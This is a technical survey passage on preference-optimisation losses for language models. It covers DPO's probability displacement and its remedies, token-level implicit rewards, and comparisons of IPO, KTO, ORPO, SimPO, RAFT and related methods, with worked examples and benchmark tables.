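Both explanations can be true. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers makes an average decline likely, while similarity helps predict which pairs contribute most to it. The evidence for similarity is stronger, because the CHES score correctly ranked groups of pairs in advance and the decline appeared with and without fine-tuning.

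### Remedies

As a remedy, Razin and colleagues dropped the pairs whose two answers were most similar. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. But this discards nearly all the data, and when they kept more than 15% of the pairs, the refusal rate fell again. Training on more varied answers from several models, labelled by people, also prevented the problem.

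*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, a method for learning from pairs of similar answers without applying the DPO loss to them. ComPO makes small random changes to the policy's output layer, checks whether each change raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and combines the results into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities fails this check, even if it widens the margin. ComPO improved length-adjusted win rates on several model families, and the probability changes on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

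Another common remedy adds a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) used such a term when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks involving financial filings. The preferred answers stayed close to their original probability, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely.

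Even so, the model's accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell by 30 percentage points, while its accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed. The sorting task required a single label, but most of the preferred training answers were around 200 words long, which may have contributed to the drop. Yuan didn't train a model without the supervised term, so we can't tell whether the term helped or hurt. Still, the result shows that keeping the probability of preferred answers high isn't enough to protect a model's other abilities. *ECHO* (2026) similarly finds that a supervised term doesn't prevent a collapse in vocabulary, which it traces to a shared shift in the model's final hidden state.

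Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty from which DPO is derived. In their loss, SquaredPO, each answer has its own β, which is the usual value divided by π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If a preferred answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back up. Only 4.21% of the preferred summaries that fell in the first pass kept falling throughout, compared with DPO's 99.63%. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's summaries to those of the starting model:

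| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from training too long, but it never beat DPO's result after one pass. Stopping DPO early would have worked just as well in this experiment. Neither method improved much on the starting model, so the experiment was a poor test of how much a remedy like SquaredPO can add to successful training.

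Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute the decline to the missing Z. Without it, the loss contains no information about answers outside the pair, so probability can leak to them. Their remedy, N-DPO, penalises changes in the combined probability of the two answers:

penalty = λ · [ log( ( π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x) ) / ( π_ref(y_w | x) + π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]²

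Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the table of policies with equal losses, Canberra and Sydney start with a combined probability of 0.60. The policy that moves them to 0.53 and 0.07 keeps that total, so its penalty is zero. The policy that lowers them to 0.11 and 0.015 has a penalty of about 2.5λ. For real answers, N-DPO uses an average probability per token, because the probability of a long text is tiny and very sensitive to small changes.

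With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. They also found that under ordinary DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in an answer typically fell by about 10. That fall alone makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. N-DPO reduced these extreme falls and left the other tokens much as they were. A large drop in the probability of a preferred answer can therefore come from a few tokens, which may be why DPO can improve a model's writing even as the preferred answers become less likely.

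## The per-token reward inside a DPO model

A DPO model's implicit reward for an answer is a sum with one term per token:

implicit reward = Σ β · log( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

These terms take almost no compute and look like token-level rewards, but the original derivation treats the answer as a single action, so it doesn't justify interpreting any one term on its own. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues justify this by deriving DPO again in the token-by-token formulation.

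### From action values to log-ratios

The derivation uses two quantities. The value V of an unfinished text is the most a policy can expect to earn from there on, counting both rewards and the KL penalty. The action value Q of a possible next token adds up the token's own reward, the reference model's part of the KL penalty, and the value of the text that results:

Q(text, token) = r(text, token) + β · log π_ref(token | text) + V(text + token)

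Because of the KL penalty, the best policy doesn't always choose the token with the highest Q. It spreads its probability:

π*(token | text) = exp( ( Q(text, token) − V(text) ) / β )

A language model turns logits into probabilities with the same formula, where Q corresponds to the logits and V makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logits of any language model are therefore the optimal action values for some reward. This holds even for an untrained network, but its reward would be nonsense, because only training on comparisons ties the reward to human judgement.

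Taking the logarithm of the second formula and substituting the first gives

β · log( π*(token | text) / π_ref(token | text) ) = r(text, token) + V(text + token) − V(text)

Each log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the token's own reward plus the change in expected future value. When these terms are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, as Z did, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. Training is therefore unchanged, but the new derivation gives a different interpretation of the trained model.

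In the earlier example, Canberra scored 0.1 and Sydney −0.1, and the best policy moved them from a probability of 0.30 each to 0.62 and 0.08. Suppose the whole score arrives at the full stop. For the Sydney answer, the formula gives:

| | The | capital | is | Sydney | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Value before the token | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | −0.1 |
| Value after the token | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | −0.1 | 0 |
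| β × log-ratio | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.128 | 0 |

The penalty arrives at the full stop, but the log-ratio assigns it to "Sydney", the token where the value fell. The formula is the same as PPO's δ without a discount, so the log-ratio is an advantage and needs no separate critic. Its values assume that the best policy writes the rest of the answer, whereas PPO's critic predicts the reward the current policy will get.

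### What the derivation leaves open

If the −0.1 were given at "Sydney" instead of at the full stop, the value after "Sydney" would be 0 and the log-ratio would still be −0.128, so we can't tell from the log-ratios which of the two rewards is the real one. The two differ only by potential-based shaping, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, up to such a difference, DPO can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model. This ambiguity doesn't affect credit assignment, because the advantages are the same either way.

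Limited data is a bigger problem. Suppose the dataset contains only the Canberra and Sydney answers. A policy could keep the probability of each city at 0.30 and lower the probability of the full stop after "Sydney" from nearly 1 to 0.135, with most of the difference going to a comma. With β at 0.1, the margin would be 0.2 and the loss 0.60, the same as for a policy that had learned to prefer Canberra. But the log-ratio would be negative at the full stop instead of at "Sydney", and the policy would name Sydney as often as before.

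Comparisons that included answers beginning "The capital is Sydney," would expose the mistake. Training is unlikely to produce such a large error in this example, because the policy gives the full stop a probability close to 1. But longer answers contain many uncertain tokens, and training could assign the blame to any of them. Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO always fits the optimal advantages for some reward, and that the training data determines how close these are to the true advantages.

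### A false salary and a wider search

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on the Reddit summaries. In one post, someone had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250,000 and the "entry level" position to a "management" one, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The false salary and the false position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. The second error stood out even though the first came before it in the text.

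The theory predicts this behaviour, but the evidence is a few hand-picked summaries, and the researchers call for a larger study. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from its own colour-coded pair of answers, in which DPO's token rewards were imprecise.

Their second experiment tested a prediction about search. Since the log-ratios already include future value, searching for the text with the highest reward should amount to searching for the most probable text under the DPO policy. Beam search does this approximately, by keeping several of the most probable unfinished answers at each step. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often with five beams than with one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely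 long and the win rate fell, which looks like over-optimisation of a learned reward. The results fit the theory, but they show only that probable answers tend to be good, not that the value of any single token is correct.

### Giving the token values to PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use a DPO model as a source of rewards for a second round of training. Their method, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), first trains a model with DPO and then runs PPO on a fresh copy of the starting model, with this reward at every token:

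reward at token t = β₁ · log( π_dpo / π_ref ) − β₂ · log( π / π_ref )

All three probabilities are for token t given the text before it, and the second term is the usual KL penalty. The last token also gets a score from an ordinary reward model, which stops answers from becoming extremely long or short. Without that score, the best policy would be the DPO model itself when β₁ equals β₂.

The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used UltraFeedback, a large public set of rated answers. The team also moved the DPO rewards around without changing their total. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style:

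| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.40% | 13.2% |
| PPO | 19.47% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.00% | 20.3% |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77% | 19.0% |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of the answer | 21.09% | 13.1% |
| RTO, total set to the reward model's score | 27.52% | 19.2% |

The version in the last row subtracts the sum of all the DPO rewards at the final token, so each answer's total reward is the ordinary reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping, as in RED, with the DPO model's running total as the potential. It worked about as well as full RTO, so the DPO model helped by delivering reward earlier, not by scoring whole answers more accurately. Plain PPO even had the larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters to RTO's 1 billion.

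Unlike those of Chan and colleagues, these comparisons don't include a version that gives every token an equal share of the reward, so it is hard to know how much of RTO's performance comes from rewarding the right tokens.

RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval result with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off. Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why token rewards need fewer samples. For example, answers of three tokens, with two choices for each, can be rewarded with the log-probabilities that a strong model assigns. A learner given one reward per answer may have to try all eight answers to find the best. If the strong model is known to give the best answer a probability of at least one half, token rewards let the learner abandon any opening whose probability is already below that, so four tries are enough. They assume that the token rewards are correct,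 whereas RTO has to estimate them from comparisons of whole answers.

### Training on a third of the tokens

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-ratios only to decide which tokens to train on. Its method, SePO, trains a small model with DPO and uses it to score every token in the dataset. It then selects the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each preferred answer and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. A different and usually larger policy is then trained to raise the average log-probability of the first group relative to the second. If SePO selected one token from each answer about Australia, it would ideally select "Canberra" from the preferred answer and "Sydney" from the rejected one.

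With scoring models of about 1 billion parameters, SePO had the highest Arena-Hard win rate for all five policies tested, which ranged from 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 5.4% to 14.4%, while DPO raised it to 7.8%.

Token selection explains little of that lead. SimPO, a variant of DPO that also averages log-probabilities and has no reference model, trained on every token and still reached 13.6%. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of selected tokens for the same policy, the result rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half, then stayed at about 14.7% as they added more. Training on the other half made almost no difference, so leaving those tokens out brought no clear benefit.

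Poor selection, however, could leave a policy worse than before training. This happened to the smallest Llama policy when the scoring model had trained on less than 40% of the data. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter policies, the scoring model needed at least 50% and 70% of the data, respectively, to avoid this. These failures are evidence that the token values carry information and that learning them takes a lot of data.

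Token selection helped most with weaker data. Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter chat model on Anthropic's older dialogues, whose answers are often worse than the model's own. DPO lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. SePO was less reliable for maths and programming, where it led in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the policy is supposed to learn.

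### A limit on drift at every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, change the loss itself. They noticed that when DPO trained on film reviews, the policy drifted from the reference model faster along rejected answers than along preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, measures this drift at every position and subtracts the difference from DPO's margin:

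loss = −log σ( DPO margin − β · [ D(rejected) − D(preferred) ] )

D is the sum of KL(π_ref ‖ π) over the positions in an answer. At each position, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one in the answer. The extra terms come from the derivation, which measures each token's advantage under the reference model instead of the best policy.

The correction can remove nearly all the credit that a policy gets for penalizing the wrong token, as with the full stop after "Sydney". At that position, the reference model nearly always writes a full stop and the policy does so only 13.5% of the time, so the drift is about 2. Multiplied by a β of 0.1, this removes almost the whole margin of 0.2. For positions in a shared opening, the drift is the same in both answers and cancels.

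Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO balances following preferences and keeping answers varied better than DPO does, on film reviews and dialogue. The gain is less clear on general benchmarks. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, TDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 20.1% to 17.4% after scores were adjusted for length, but did not beat it on the unadjusted scores, and the two tied on Arena-Hard. *TGDPO* (2025) also describes TDPO's performance as "very close to that of DPO".

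*TGDPO* proposes using the token rewards of an already trained model to guide a second round of DPO. In one set of AlpacaEval 2 results, TGDPO scored 12.8% with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with token rewards from SimPO, while TDPO scored 11.0%. The choice of model for the token rewards evidently mattered far more than the decision to use them.

*TokenRatio* (2026) argues that earlier token-level methods still model preferences between whole answers and mostly spread one signal across the tokens. It instead applies the Bradley-Terry model to next-token choices, with weights that account for differences in the preceding text. Its labels still come from whole answers. The paper calls the result a surrogate and does not assume that better choices at each token always produce a better answer.

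### Checking the values against marked errors

ProcessBench is a collection of maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, so it allows a more systematic test than coloured summaries. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses it to test a DPO model and Implicit PRM, a reward model that also scores text by a log-ratio. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the model must find the first error, with accuracy on correct ones, where it must report no error.

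Implicit PRM averaged 23.8 out of 100 when each step's score was the log-ratio of everything written up to that point. Using only the current step's tokens raised the average to 25.4. This improvement would be expected if log-ratios measure changes in value, since a running total mixes the current step with earlier ones. But both averages are low, and the scores fell to 16.9 and 18.8 on the hardest set of problems. The paper's own model, trained to predict the value of unfinished solutions, beat both log-ratio models with either scoring method.

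The ranking of tokens also changes during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compares the sizes of DPO's token rewards at successive checkpoints with those at the end. The overall ranking moved closer to the final one, but the overlap in the top 20% of tokens remained limited. The credit that a method reads from a single checkpoint, as RTO and SePO do, may therefore depend on when training stopped.

### How implicit rewards handle new answers

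Token values are unlikely to be reliable if their sum ranks answers badly. On *RMGAP*, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 55.4%, while a reward model built on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size averaged 68.0%. The two were trained on different data, so the type of reward may not explain the gap.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, removed that difference. They trained both kinds of reward from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The only difference was whether the score came from a linear head or from log-ratios. The table shows how often each ranked a pair correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

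| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did much worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. An even simpler test used four written answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both the implicit reward and the linear head learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the linear head was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

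Razin and colleagues trace this to how each score changes in training. A linear head computes a score from the hidden state of the complete answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers the probabilities of others. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, "Sure" becomes less likely, although it means the same.

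This matters for RTO, which applies DPO's token values to answers that the policy has just written. A good word that was missing from the training data could get a negative reward. The ordinary reward model's score can correct the answer's total, but not the reward at that word.

Another explanation for the weakness had been that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose correct answer is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the linear head, but couldn't write a single correct route.

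The table shows that implicit rewards trained on chat were clearly better at judging maths and code. Razin and colleagues' account doesn't explain this result, and they leave the reason open.

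## IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and RAFT: what each method removes

DPO drops the separate reward model and reinforcement learning at the same time, but a method can also keep one and drop the other. Two questions therefore sort the alternatives:

| | Uses reinforcement learning | Doesn't use reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO | RAFT, RRHF, SLiC-HF on new answers |
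| No separate reward model | SP3O | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, SLiC-HF on existing comparisons |

The table shows how each method updates the policy but doesn't show where its data comes from. For some of their experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had the starting model write five new answers to each prompt, and an existing ranking model, PairRM, picked the best and the worst. They then trained models on those pairs with SimPO, DPO and the other methods, so in these experiments even the methods in the bottom row relied on a model to rank the answers.

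### Keeping the reward model: RAFT, RRHF and SLiC-HF

Reward-ranked fine-tuning, from *RAFT* (2023), repeats rejection sampling in rounds. Each round samples K answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy names Canberra three times in four and K is 4. At least one answer names Canberra in 99.6% of groups, so the policy is trained on answers that are nearly always right.

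RAFT trains on every token in the selected answer with equal weight and doesn't train on the other answers. The plain policy gradient would do the same with a reward of 1 for the highest-scoring answer and 0 for the rest. "Sydney" becomes less likely only because probabilities add up to 1. RAFT uses the scores only to pick the highest-scoring answer, so it would still train on that answer if all four were wrong.

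RAFT generates answers and trains on them in separate steps, so it needs less memory than PPO. The separation also lets researchers inspect the selected answers before training, which *RAFT* recommends for noticing when a policy is exploiting the reward model's errors.

Two other methods from 2023 use the order of the answers in the loss itself. *RRHF* (2023) compares average log-probabilities per token, while Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, compare totals. Meng and colleagues write the two losses for a pair as follows, with y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one, and |y| for the number of tokens:

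RRHF loss = max( 0, log π(y_l | x) / |y_l| − log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| ) − λ · log π(y_w | x)

SLiC-HF loss = max( 0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x) ) − λ · log π(y_w | x)

The first term falls to zero once the preferred answer is ahead by any amount in RRHF, or by at least δ in SLiC-HF. The last term is ordinary imitation of the preferred answer.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) groups RRHF with RAFT because both relied on external reward models to rank answers. But RRHF's loss needs only the order of the answers, so a human ranking would also work. SLiC-HF belongs in both rows of the table. Zhao and colleagues showed that it can learn from human comparisons of another model's answers, without a reward model. It can also train on new answers from the fine-tuned model, but nobody has compared those, so a ranking or reward model has to order them.

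### Keeping reinforcement learning: SP3O

*SP3O* turns comparisons directly into the weights of a policy-gradient update. Judges compare two segments of behaviour, and the share p who prefer one of them gives an estimated difference in reward:

D = log( p / (1 − p) )

This inverts the Bradley-Terry formula. If 88% of judges prefer a segment, D is 2. The update multiplies D by probability ratios, clipped as in PPO, and every step in a segment has the same D.

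The method assumes that judges consider both what happens in a segment and how well things are likely to go afterwards. Their guess about what follows matters more when segments are short, but longer segments give fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the amount of feedback.

In its language-model test, *SP3O* trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to write less toxic text, treating each sentence as a segment. It consistently did better than an online version of DPO and about as well as P3O, a related algorithm that compares whole answers. As answer length increased from 64 tokens to 128 and then 256, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two took longer.

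This is some evidence for assigning credit to smaller parts of an answer, but all the judgements came from a toxicity classifier. SP3O also got more comparisons per step because longer answers contain more sentences. These comparisons added no cost with a classifier, but would be expensive with human judges. The robot experiments used 50 simulated judgements for every pair.

### IPO: a target for the gap

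When a pair has only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry model, which can predict that everyone prefers Canberra to Sydney only if the difference in their scores is infinite. DPO's best policy then gives Sydney zero probability, however large the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

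Small samples are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer Canberra, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Ordinary RLHF is partly protected because in practice reward models don't fit such data perfectly and their scores stay finite.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a family of objectives that reward a policy for some function of the probability that people prefer its answers, minus a KL penalty. RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds of that probability. An increase from 99% to 99.6% then earns as much as one from 50% to 73%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Its loss is:

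loss = ( h − 1 / (2τ) )²

h = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The number τ controls how strongly training penalizes drift, as β does in DPO. The term h is the gap that DPO multiplies by β. With τ at 0.1, the target for h is 5. If training has raised the log-probability of Canberra by 1 and lowered that of Sydney by 1, h is 2 and the loss is 9. Training then widens this gap until it reaches 5, and would narrow it if it exceeded 5.

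When labellers disagree, the best gap is smaller. The table compares the two methods for a single pair with many labels, with β and τ both at 0.1:

| Share who prefer Canberra | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

IPO uses the same pairs and reference model as DPO, and likewise gives all the tokens in an answer the same weight. But its target applies to the total gap between the two answers, so the change needed per token depends on their length. If all tokens shared the change equally, a target gap of 5 would require a shift of 0.5 per token for two five-token answers and 0.005 for two 500-token answers.

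The original IPO experiments used toy problems with two to four possible answers and no language model. In one, the data had one comparison for each pair among three answers, and one answer won both of its comparisons. DPO pushed that answer's probability to 1 at every value of τ, while IPO kept the policy close to the reference when τ was large. These results confirm the theory but don't show how often DPO's overfitting harms a real language model.

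### KTO: good and bad answers without pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. A company is more likely to have single ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation for this kind of data. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less.

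KTO applies this idea to the log-ratio r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ):

loss for a good answer = λ_good · [ 1 − σ( β · (r − z) ) ]

loss for a bad answer = λ_bad · [ 1 − σ( β · (z − r) ) ]

The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and the two λ values weight good and bad answers. Suppose training has moved the probability of Canberra from 0.30 to 0.82, Sydney from 0.30 to 0.11, and all other answers combined from 0.40 to 0.07. Then z is about 0.6. With β at 0.1 and both λ values at 1, the loss is 0.49 for Canberra, labeled good, and 0.46 for Sydney, labeled bad.

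Calculating z exactly would mean sampling many answers, so the software estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that z forces the policy to learn what makes an answer good, because crudely raising the probability of good answers also raises z, which cancels the gain.

KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO, which gives its largest updates to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. KTO's updates shrink when r is far from z in either direction, so an answer labeled good has little effect if the policy has made it very unlikely. This helps if the label is a mistake, but the policy may never learn from the answer if the label is right.

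KTO also gives every token in an answer the same weight. In DPO, both answers in a pair open with "The capital is", so the updates to those tokens cancel. KTO has no pairs, so if the data contains only the wrong answer, "The capital is Sydney", training also makes its harmless opening less likely. This error averages out only if the data has enough good answers with similar openings.

To compare KTO with DPO on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer. They trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 53.5% of the problems after KTO, 40.0% after DPO and 39.0% before preference training. KTO still reached 50.0% when it used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. On tests of general knowledge and programming, KTO and DPO differed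 by less than one percentage point.

KTO also worked with unbalanced data. After the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and raised λ_good to compensate, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO. In another experiment, on the OpenAssistant conversation dataset, GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's 65.2% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the DPO model. The KTO figure fell to 63.1% when training used only one answer per prompt, which is 72% less data. The margins of error were nearly 4 points either way, so these results are stronger evidence that KTO can match DPO than that it can beat it.

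### ORPO: one stage and one model

Odds ratio preference optimisation, from *ORPO* (2024), merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage and drops the reference model. It still needs preference pairs. *RainbowPO* (2024), which puts several DPO variants into one framework, gives the loss as:

loss = −log p(y_w) − λ · log σ( log( p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w)) ) − log( p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l)) ) )

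Here p(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, exp( log π(y | x) / |y| ). The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, and the second compares the odds of the two answers.

In the first example, "The capital is Canberra ." had a log-probability of −0.90 and the Sydney answer had −1.59. Dividing each by five tokens and exponentiating gives p = 0.84 for Canberra and 0.73 for Sydney. The odds are therefore 5.1 and 2.7, a log-odds difference of 0.64. With λ at 0.1, the supervised term adds 0.18 to the loss and the preference term adds 0.04, so most of the training signal comes from imitation.

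*ORPO* uses odds because a plain probability ratio would suppress rejected answers too strongly in a model that is still learning the task. Suppose Canberra's typical token probability stays at 0.84 and the training target is a difference of 2 between the two answers. Sydney's typical token probability then has to fall from 0.73 to 0.41 if the difference is measured in log-odds, but to 0.11 if it is measured in log-probabilities.

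ORPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, but the weight differs between the two answers. The supervised term raises the probability of only the preferred answer, and the odds formula gives more weight to whichever answer has the higher p. An opening shared by both answers therefore becomes more likely, even though it didn't affect which one was preferred. The supervised term also counters DPO's tendency to make preferred answers less likely.

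Using fewer training stages may worsen results. Meng and colleagues found that ORPO did better when it started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning than from a base model. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, ORPO scored 36.5% on GSM8K, below both DPO and the starting model, though it beat DPO by 3.4 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

### SimPO: averaging over tokens

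Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model. Meng and colleagues object that the reference model takes extra memory and computation, and that it creates a mismatch between training and use. DPO's implicit reward compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's, but the policy generates answers using only its own probabilities. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

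SimPO uses that average as its reward:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − β · log π(y_l | x) / |y_l| − γ )

The margin γ keeps the loss high until the preferred answer leads by a clear amount. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, even past γ, unlike in IPO, where exceeding the target raises it.

Averaging matters because each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. For example, if a 5-token answer has a log-probability of −10 and a 20-token answer has −20, the long answer has the lower total but the higher average, at −1 per token against −2. If people preferred the long answer, β is 2 and γ is 1, the policy already ranks the pair correctly by average, and the loss is 0.31. With totals, the loss would be 21, and training would strongly raise the probability of the long answer only because it is long.

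DPO is partly protected because the reference model also gives long answers low log-probabilities, and the ratio cancels much of the effect. SimPO has no reference model, so it lacks this protection. In one set of Mistral experiments, SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%. With total log-probabilities instead of averages, the rate fell to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the policy wrote long, repetitive text. With the margin γ set to zero, the rate was 16.8%, so the margin accounted for most of SimPO's lead over DPO in this setting.

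A larger margin isn't always better. As γ increased, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

Every token in an answer has the same weight, which depends on the answer's length. If the preferred answer has 5 tokens and the rejected one has 10, each token of a shared opening is pushed up by 1/5 and down by 1/10. The opening therefore becomes more likely even though it didn't affect the choice. Averaging causes the same distortion in GRPO.

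SimPO reduced running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard version of DPO. DPO can get much of the same memory saving if the software runs the reference model separately from training.

### Do the variants beat a well-tuned DPO?

Meng and colleagues compared all these losses on two model families, and tuned the settings of each method. The "base" models had been through supervised fine-tuning on public data only, while the "instruct" models were finished assistants. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

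| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
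| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, while IPO, KTO and ORPO scored below DPO in every setting. The order was less consistent on Arena-Hard, which doesn't adjust for length. SimPO beat DPO there by 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the other three each beat DPO in at least one setting.

These tests come from the SimPO paper, and a language model judged the answers. But SimPO also beat DPO in Yang and colleagues' independent experiments with SePO. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote to compare models, SimPO training moved a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 from 36th place to 25th. A strong reward model had labelled the training pairs, so the improvement wasn't due to the loss alone.

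Whether KTO beats DPO depends on the benchmark. KTO scored much higher than DPO on school maths in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, but lower on open-ended requests in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Both teams used similar Mistral models and the same UltraFeedback prompts. Meng and colleagues searched for good settings for each method, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly used DPO's default learning rate for every method, which should have favoured DPO. The choice of benchmark is therefore a more likely explanation than poor tuning of DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues also conclude that no single loss is best for every task.

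*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) shows that KTO belongs to a family of losses that estimate the distance between the distributions of good and bad answers. The losses differ in how they measure that distance. KTO uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The paper also extends the family to rankings of five answers.

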